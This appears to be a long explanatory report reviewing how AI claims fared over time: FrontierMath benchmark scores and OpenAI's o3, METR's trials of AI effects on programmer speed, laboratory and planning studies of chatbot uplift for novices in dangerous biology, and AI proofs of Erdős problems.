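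Marcus was right about the disclosure, as Epoch's apology shows. His comparison with Theranos goes too far, because ARC Prize had itself verified the preview's puzzle scores in December. The later result that fell short came from a different model with less computing. Still, OpenAI had demonstrated one system and then sold another under the same name, and viewers of the livestream could reasonably have expected to get what they saw. Marcus's advice to wait for outside testing before believing a company's presentation was sound, and anyone who followed it in December would have avoided the mistake about o3.

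### Scores after April 2025

Public models took most of 2025 to catch up with the December figure. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), no model had reached 25% in Epoch's tests as of September 2025, though GPT-5 had 24.83% (72 of 290 problems). Scores rose quickly after that.

| Date | Model | Score on Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
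| November 2024 | Best available | about 2% |
| December 2024 | o3 preview (OpenAI's test) | about 25% |
| April 2025 | o3 as released | about 10% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 24.8% |
| End of 2025 | Best available | 40.7% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI's test) | 51.7% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (corrected problems) | 87% |

The year-end figure comes from a review of forecasts by Epoch AI, and the GPT-5.5 score comes from *AI Benchmark Update* (2026). *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best score at 94% by September 2026.

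Scores on Tier 4 rose almost as fast. Epoch had said that AI might not solve some of the tier's problems for decades. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 31% of the tier, and in May 2026 *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported 48% for a system with no limit on its compute. Epoch's staff entered the problems for that test, so the system's developers never saw them. A month later, Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on a corrected version of the tier.

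The corrections greatly affect how the older scores should be read. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the release of the second version on 12 June, the share had risen to 42%, with 135 of the 350 problems corrected and 12 removed, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch had previously known of errors in only 2%, and had allowed for at most 10% in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Epoch checked other people's claims but had not verified its own claim that its answer key was right, and it took 19 months to correct that claim.

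In Tiers 1–3, 128 of the 300 problems were faulty. If a correct solution earned nothing on any of those, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 57%. The year-end score of 40.7% would then correspond to

40.7 / 57.3 ≈ 71%

of the sound problems, and GPT-5.5's 51.7% to about 90%. These are upper estimates, because models may have received credit for some of the faulty problems. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) confirms that scores rose across the board on the corrected set while the ranking of models stayed similar. Part of the jump between April and June 2026 was therefore ability that earlier models already had. The same errors must have held down o3's score in April 2025 too.

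### What a reader who stopped in April 2025 would have believed

Epoch's retest found that o3 solved about one FrontierMath problem in ten, while OpenAI had advertised a score two and a half times as high. This is still correct for the released o3 on the original test. But GPT-5 more than doubled o3's score within five months, and the best models had quadrupled it by the end of the year. By the following summer, they were solving nearly nine problems in ten on the corrected test. Someone who stopped following the subject after the retest would have missed these gains and could easily have concluded that AI was bad at advanced mathematics and that reports of rapid progress were marketing.

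The retest was evidence for the trend, which critics could have refuted only by showing that successive models weren't improving when tested in the same way. Even 10% was about five times the score of the best models in November 2024, although Epoch had changed its testing software in between. In the same round of tests, o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, scored between 15% and 19%.

It was also a mistake to read 10% as a poor score without knowing how people would do. Epoch AI later invited about forty strong math undergraduates and experts to MIT, divided them into eight teams, and gave them 4.5 hours and internet access to work on 23 of the problems. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that o4-mini scored 22%, which was higher than the average team but lower than the teams' combined score.

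The 25% figure was a poor guide to the product OpenAI sold in April but a fairly good guide to what public models could do by September. A company with a large computing budget can demonstrate a level of performance months before it can sell that performance at an ordinary price. A retest of the cheaper product is the right evidence for a customer deciding whether to buy it, but the expensive demonstration, if genuine, was also relevant for predicting how soon AI will be able to do advanced mathematics.

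A score of 94% still doesn't measure how well AI does on problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes Epoch's successor test, which consists of 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. A model has to settle each one with a formal proof on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four systems solved none. AI systems had already resolved several open problems elsewhere, but their developers often didn't disclose how many attempts or how much computing it took.

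## The finding that AI slowed programmers down, and how long it was repeated

In July 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Unlike the claims about GPT-4, new materials and o3, this finding was unfavorable to AI, and it came from a careful experiment. Nobody has shown that METR measured the slowdown wrongly. But the experiment tested tools from early 2025, and by February 2026 the same researchers thought AI was probably speeding programmers up. Other people were still presenting the 19% figure as news in July 2026.

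### The 2025 trial

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI made programmers faster, but many used artificial exercises, such as writing a very basic web server. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on work that skilled programmers were doing anyway.

The researchers recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Listing the tasks in advance kept developers from looking more productive by splitting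 the same work into more pieces.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without it.

The researchers defined the effect of AI as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

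so a positive number is a slowdown. They estimated *S* at +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Simply dividing the two raw averages gives +34%, but the coin flips had happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% corrects for that.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reran the analysis from METR's public data and got a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the kind of average. Lijo also calculated that AI could have helped on as few as 3% or as many as 82% of the tasks. The range is wide because each task was done only once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. An average slowdown of 19% is compatible with AI saving time on many of the tasks.

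Almost everyone had expected AI to speed up the work. Before the trial, 34 economics experts predicted on average that AI would cut the time by 39%, and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%. The developers expected to save 24%, and after finishing the work they thought they had saved 20%. Their forecasts of how long a task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), but they misjudged how AI affected those times.

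METR's researchers considered this misjudgment a more robust finding than the slowdown. They thought about basing the title of their main chart on the phrase "Developers Overestimate Speedup", but decided that this would downplay a slowdown they had measured (METR, 2025). They kept the slowdown in the title and added as many qualifications as would fit.

### Why AI cost the developers time

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent the time they saved, and more, on writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them, and were idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

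Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI was unreliable and lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-time contributors have. None of these would apply in the same way to a beginner or to someone starting a small new project. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might greatly speed up such work, and that better models might speed up developers even in the setting they had tested.

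Willison, the programmer who had taken notes on the o3 livestream, thought the developers were still learning to use the tools. A quarter of them had worked faster with AI, including the only one with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that some earlier studies had found speed-ups among developers with no more experience than METR's. METR also saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But if the skill takes longer than that to learn, only one developer in the trial had enough experience to show it.

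### The second experiment

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported on 24 February 2026 that they had run a larger experiment with newer tools, starting in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
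|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

If tasks take 18% less time, a returning developer would finish about 22% more of them in a day (1 / 0.82 ≈ 1.22). But both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI saved time.

The change since the first trial is better supported. Assuming the two estimates are independent, the change from +19% to −18% is a little over twice its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the two trials aren't fully comparable, because six of the original developers didn't take part again and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour.

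METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the data suggest newer models "cause material acceleration". The two statements are consistent if METR was fairly confident about the direction of the effect but had little idea of its size.

### How missing tasks hide a speed-up

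By late 2025 many developers didn't want to work without AI, even for pay, and some refused to join the experiment. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", when the same work would take 20 hours without it.

Here is a made-up example of what this does to the estimate. Ana has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours without AI. AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six. Her real saving is

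(4 × 1 + 6 × 2) / 20 − 1 = 16 / 20 − 1 = −20%

Now suppose she holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up. The experiment then includes seven tasks, which would take 14 hours without AI and 13 with it, a saving of only 7%.

Ben also has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on all of them. Together, Ana and Ben would need 40 hours without AI and 26 with it, so the real saving is 35%. If Ben refuses to take part and Ana holds back her three tasks, the researchers will still report 7%.

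The coin flip can't fix this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit. The bias can even make a time saving look like a slowdown. If AI made Ana's other six tasks 10% slower, it would still save her 14% of her time across all her tasks, but an experiment that included only those six would show a 10% slowdown.

Another problem was that some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others started an AI agent, a program that carries out a whole task on its own, and worked on something else while it ran, so they found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

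METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true benefit for these developers. It thought only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the bias, but AI was likely to matter most for those people and tasks. The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem, which Becker and colleagues listed in 2025 among the factors whose effect was unclear.

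Every alternative METR is considering has a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from picking tasks, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Making each developer work entirely with or entirely without AI would also prevent this, but even more people might refuse to join. Short experiments with higher pay might keep more developers in the study but would be more expensive.

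### How the update travelled

The original finding was still circulating while the second experiment was running. On 5 January 2026, Fortune published *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026), which called METR's trial "recent". According to a note at the bottom, a version of the story had first appeared in July 2025. Rogelberg did include the researchers' warning that later tools might help.

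People misread the February update in opposite ways. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post of 4 April, warned readers about posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. Those posts treated the estimate as established, although METR itself distrusted it.

Nine days later another blog post, *METR's February 2026 Update* (2026), said in its headline that developers were "Still 19% Slower With AI". A month earlier the same blog had published *AI Makes Developers 19% Slower* (2026), which attributed the old result to research from February 2026. A reader of these posts would have thought METR had just confirmed the slowdown.

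Academics got it wrong as well. In August, *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI programming (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), said that the follow-up had left the original developers' estimate "essentially unchanged". The estimate had actually moved by 37 percentage points, from 19% more time to 18% less. The review's table lists the first trial as "−19% (slowdown)" and the second as −18%, so Michels and colleagues seem to have read both minus signs as slowdowns. The mistake was easy to make because METR's update reported "a speedup of -18%", which sounds like a slowdown.

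Other writers simply repeated the first result. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) and *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), from May and June, both cited the 19% when summarizing the evidence on productivity. They described the 2025 trial accurately, but readers interested in 2026 tools also needed the update. On 24 July the Chinese portal Sina ran *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) ("Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%"). It presented the original trial as news more than a year after METR published it, and didn't mention the update.

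These examples can't show how many people heard about the update, but one blogger's experience is suggestive. In *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, the blogger recalls that the original study was "all over the place", but they had only just come across the correction from "back in February".

By February 2026 the slowdown finding was out of date, but METR had no reliable figure to replace it. Writers who wanted a number had to use either the old one or one that METR didn't trust.

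### What other measurements suggest

In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, such as building a nice dashboard for unimportant data. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they remembered how badly developers had misjudged their own speed in 2025.

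In another attempt, METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent and estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13, and the researcher who did the analysis considered them a soft upper limit.

Company records avoid the problem of self-reports, but they usually measure the amount of code produced. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that Microsoft engineers who adopted these agents in January 2026 merged 29% more pull requests in February than they would have without them, and 20% more in March and April. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it means accepting it.) Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated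 from this that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher there gets done, if the code is as good and as concise as before, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

By contrast, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found a small gain, about a third of a standard deviation, that had stayed steady as new studies came out. That steadiness is weaker evidence against progress than it seems, because the estimate is a running average that includes all the older studies. It would change slowly even if newer models were helping much more.

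### More code and more software

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) tracked code from writing to finished product. They used records of about 300 million events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026, to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After a firm adopted AI agents, its programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. Earlier AI assistants, which mainly suggest code as a person types, had raised these by 12% and 5%, but neither increase was statistically significant.

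Finished work rose much less. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks that firms completed and put into use, as well as whole projects and features. Both counts went up slightly after firms adopted agents, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the data exclude an increase of more than 12%. The economists found no sign that tasks had become longer, so bigger tasks probably don't explain the gap.

They traced it to code review, in which another programmer checks a change before the firm accepts it. With agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a month and its reviewers have time for 110. If AI raises the number written to 130, only 110 get through, so writing 30% more code increases output by only 10%. If each change also takes 10% longer to review, the reviewers can handle only 100, and output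 doesn't rise at all.

When the study reached a wider audience in October, Slashdot's headline was *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). This overstates the result, because Chen and Stratton's data are consistent with a 10% increase in software, which would be a lot.

A study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang shows a similar pattern with larger numbers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases. More apps also reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match. So some of the extra coding doesn't lead to more releases, and some of what developers release may have little value to anyone.

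Firms may have to change more than their tools to benefit from AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that had ordered a doubling of output, found that the returns from AI varied widely between developers and over time. It compares AI with the computer systems that firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only when firms also reorganized their work, built new skills and decentralized decisions. Better models may not be enough either. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared the work of 1,208 developers in the week before and the week after they switched to a newer model. It found that they did not get more done after the switch, though a week gave them little time to change how they worked.

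None of this supports the finding that AI slows programmers down by 19%. In the example of the reviewers, every programmer writes code 30% faster, but the firm ships no more software. METR measured how long experienced developers take to finish a given task, and its second experiment suggests that AI now shortens that time, though by an unknown amount. Its separate tests also show AI completing longer and longer programming tasks alone. Chen and Stratton measured how much more software a firm finishes, and found an increase of at most 12% up to March 2026. A manager deciding whether to buy AI tools needs to know both the time saved per task and the increase in finished software.

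## Whether chatbots help novices with dangerous biology: decisions made before the experiments

METR could test its claim about programmers by watching them work, but nobody can run the equivalent experiment on whether a chatbot would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as written plans that experts grade or laboratory work with safer materials. AI companies and governments had to decide on safeguards before anyone had run a large laboratory trial. The results of the first one came out in February 2026, after newer models had replaced most of those it tested.

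### The warning to Congress

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might soon allow many more people to carry out a large biological attack. He based this on six months of work with biosecurity experts (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). They had found that models at the time could fill in some of the steps that people can't learn from Google or textbooks, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing steps in two to three years, unless companies added safeguards.

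This forecast had a deadline between July 2025 and July 2026, but outsiders had little evidence to check it against. Amodei gave only a broad outline of the findings and offered senators private briefings, presumably because a full account could have helped an attacker.

Within months, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies with the most advanced AI models to test whether those models could help produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Researchers had begun to study the question before Biden signed the order. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports one of the first controlled studies, conducted at the research institute RAND.

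### Two studies of planning in early 2024

RAND recruited researchers to play the attackers and gave 15 teams, most with three members, seven weeks to plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In the main comparison, four teams could use only the internet, and eight could also use one of two chatbots from summer 2023. Eight experts scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale. The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and the teams without averaged 3.52, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64).

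Mouton and colleagues concluded that existing chatbots could not help with planning such an attack, but 12 teams are too few to show that the chatbots made no difference. Their published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of a chatbot. The study could not have distinguished a gain of 0.8 points, more than a fifth of the average score without AI, from no gain. One of the chatbots also refused many detailed questions, so the study partly measured its safeguards rather than its knowledge.

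None of the plans scored in the "satisfactory" range, with or without AI, which was more reassuring than the comparison. The best plan came from an extra team of chatbot specialists, who scored well mostly because they read scientific papers carefully.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger exercise with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some had GPT-4 and the internet, others only the internet, and graders marked their answers out of ten. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said the result was inconclusive.

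That was a fair description, because a result that isn't statistically significant shows only that chance could have produced it. RAND was less careful in its announcement. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND said language models do not increase the risk of an attack, although it had tested only whether they help people write a plan.

### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

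In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models, without knowing whether the model needed them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". The company's policy required the stricter standard unless it could establish that a model was well below a danger threshold, and it could no longer do that.

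The protections included separate AI filters that check what users ask and what the model writes and block a narrow range of material about weapons. Anthropic also added security controls to stop anyone from stealing the model. It admitted the filters might sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives some of the evidence the company had. In trials lasting up to two days, people using a version of Claude without safeguards wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon, with fewer critical mistakes, than people with only the internet. But a laboratory pilot in 2024 had shown no benefit from AI. It had only eight participants, the tasks were basic, and even the participants without AI did surprisingly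 well. Anthropic thought the pilot was weak evidence about AI either way, but took it as a hint that inexperience might be less of an obstacle than people assumed.

In July 2025 OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent under its stricter biological safeguards, also as a precaution and without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. By then, according to Anthropic, every published safety framework from a leading AI company mentioned biological risk. The US government's AI Action Plan that summer included national security testing of models and better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

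### The laboratory trial

The first large laboratory trial began about five weeks after Anthropic's decision. The nonprofit Active Site ran it with money from the pandemic prevention group Sentinel Bio and from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the work. The funders had input on parts of the design but no authority over it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for four hours each weekday from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone received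 safety training but had to work out how to do five tasks themselves. Three of these, the core tasks, together represented the main steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most overestimated how well the novices would do and greatly overestimated how much the chatbots would help them. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest.

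| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 40% | 30% |
| Assumption behind the trial's design | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 16% | 8% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between.

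The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, and calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. A standard formula suggests they would have needed about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had, to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% four times out of five.

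The partial results look better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059), and the AI group finished about six days sooner. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Together, these results suggest that AI helped a little and make a very large effect unlikely.

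Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with chatbots became less confident that the chatbots were helping, while participants without them became more confident that chatbots would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot.

### What later work adds

In the same month as the laboratory trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a much larger effect on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices got about 5% right with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. On long written answers about virology, the group without AI scored slightly higher.

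*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, repeats the 4.16 figure and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It also cites evidence that current models can give accurate guidance on recreating a dangerous virus. This is close to what Amodei predicted, though a novice might still be unable to follow the guidance.

Amazon's researchers found less evidence of uplift in biology. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with limited scientific training to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts judged some of the AI-assisted instructions to be as good as a specialist's. But even excellent instructions can add little to what a search engine provides, and the researchers confirmed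 a material benefit only for radiological weapons.

The most informative follow-up, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from one of the 2025 trial's core tasks. Participants had to settle a design on a computer and then carry it out by hand. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task. The rest appeared to have failed because of poor laboratory work.

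The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had attempted a design that could have worked, so the success rate for the manual part may have been as high as

12 / 29 ≈ 41%

The true rate for an average novice could be lower, since people who chose a workable design may also have been better in the laboratory. But the chatbots had often given wrong advice at the computer stage, where they would be expected to help most. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. So although the trial is good evidence about the chatbots of mid-2025, it is an unreliable guide to what a novice could do with newer ones.

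### Why the trials come too late

According to a post for METR (2026) by a researcher who helped run the trial, four people worked on it for more than a year, and it cost a total of $1.9 million. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants before the eight weeks could begin. AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

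Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The researchers gave participants GPT-5 when it was released on 7 August, with only about two weeks left. The paper came out 180 days after the last session. The analysis of the chatbots' mistakes took until November 2026, more than 14 months after the trial ended.

Shortening the trial would make the other problem worse. Only nine people finished in eight weeks, and fewer would have finished in four. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies or more time for participants, and either would delay the results further.

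As long as models did worse than experts on written biology tests, companies could reasonably think they would not be much help to an attacker. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was beating 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it means companies can no longer use these tests to argue that the model is safe. Only studies with people, which are much slower, can now support that argument.

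METR's post proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, alongside quick tests of every new model. Most of the cost is fixed, so each trial could include several models. This schedule would work only if companies could tighten their safeguards after a bad result, which they can't do with a model that anyone can download and keep. Trials with scientists would be harder to organize than trials with novices, though scientists might be able to do more harm with the same help.

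The start-up Reflection faced the same problem in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to recreate a virus with help from either its new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the trial was too small for a statistically significant result. Reflection was still in the early stages of laboratory trials, which it intended for more capable models.

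### Was the precaution premature?

Critics had reason to question the filters that Anthropic had added to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues, some of whom work for the AI companies Mistral and Cohere, reviewed the research and found it immature and often speculative, with no demonstration of an immediate risk. The laboratory trial then gave novices the model without the filters and still found no significant benefit on the main measure. The filters could also hinder legitimate biologists.

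The standard Anthropic used also has a problem. If a company must keep its safeguards until it can rule out a danger, and affordable trials can't rule it out, the safeguards will stay whatever the trials show. The 2025 trial was the largest of its kind, and even its results are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate.

The case for acting early rests partly on how long safeguards take to build. According to METR's post, filters like Anthropic's probably took teams of engineers months. A company that started only after a trial had found a large effect would have to delay its model's release or leave the model exposed while it built them. Deploying the filters early also gave Anthropic time to find their faults, and the company could still loosen them. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest routes to misuse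 require only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard.

The size of the possible harm matters too, and the forecasters' answers allow a rough estimate. They put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, where "major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Asked to suppose that a repeat trial found AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they raised this to 0.7%. If such an outbreak costs $1 trillion, the additional expected loss is

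0.004 × $1 trillion = $4 billion

for that year alone. Someone who thought there was only a 5% chance of an effect that large would still expect to lose $200 million. Safeguards would prevent only part of this, and the same forecasters had just overestimated what chatbots could do. Still, a small chance of a large effect can justify considerable expense.

After seeing the real results, the forecasters changed their estimates only slightly. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The median forecast was that 7% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks.

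The precaution was reasonable given what Anthropic knew in May 2025. Its planning trials suggested that the model gave real help, its only laboratory evidence came from eight people, and Anthropic could reverse the decision. These reasons support the safeguards, but they don't show that Opus 4 was dangerous in a novice's hands. The later trial is evidence against a large effect from that generation of models. When Amodei's deadline passed in July 2026, nobody had published a comparable trial of the models then in use.

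## AI and unsolved mathematics: a false alarm in 2025, real proofs in 2026

The biology trial took more than a year of work and still gave an uncertain answer. A formal proof needs no volunteers, and a computer can check it on the day it comes out. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems. Within a year, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and computers had checked the proofs. But in August 2026 one of those results led to a dispute about whether the computer had checked the right statement.

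### Ten problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left a large collection of problems, many still unsolved, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In mid-October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had "all been open for decades". Weil later deleted the post, but eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* preserves the wording.

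Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune (2025) reported on 20 October. GPT-5 had found published papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. The website lists a problem as open if Bloom doesn't know of a solution, so Weil was wrong to call the problems "previously unsolved", although Sellke had accurately described them as "listed as open".

The correction took days at most, because the person who kept the list could settle the matter. The search was still useful, since finding a forgotten paper saves mathematicians from solving the same problem twice. But commentators drew a broader lesson. Olson (2025), in the Bloomberg column *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier" and that GPT-5 had simply scraped the answers off the internet. The episode was good evidence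 about OpenAI's publicity but poor evidence about whether AI could solve open problems, because none of the ten was open.

People still remembered the mistake seven months later, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. In *The Verification Problem*, an essay from that month, Korbonits (2026) begins with the October blunder and then points out that this time nine mathematicians, including Bloom, had written a companion paper.

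### The proofs of 2026

By then, Erdős problems had become a common test for AI (*AI and Math State of the Art*, 2026). Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used a language model to prove one of them, problem 1196, according to *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* in Monash Lens.

The conjecture that fell in May 2026 is about distances. Put *n* points on a flat surface and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. A straight row of points gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and better arrangements give more. Erdős conjectured that the number can grow only slightly faster than *n*, or in symbols that it is at most

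*n*^(1 + *o*(1))

where *o*(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. OpenAI's model found arrangements that beat this by a fixed power of *n*. Nobody yet knows the true growth rate.

Fields medalist Tim Gowers called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026). In comments published in siliconreckoner's *About that Erdős problem*, Melanie Matchett Wood said that a success like this doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Her point doesn't cast doubt on this proof, but it is a good reason not to guess a success rate from the announcements.

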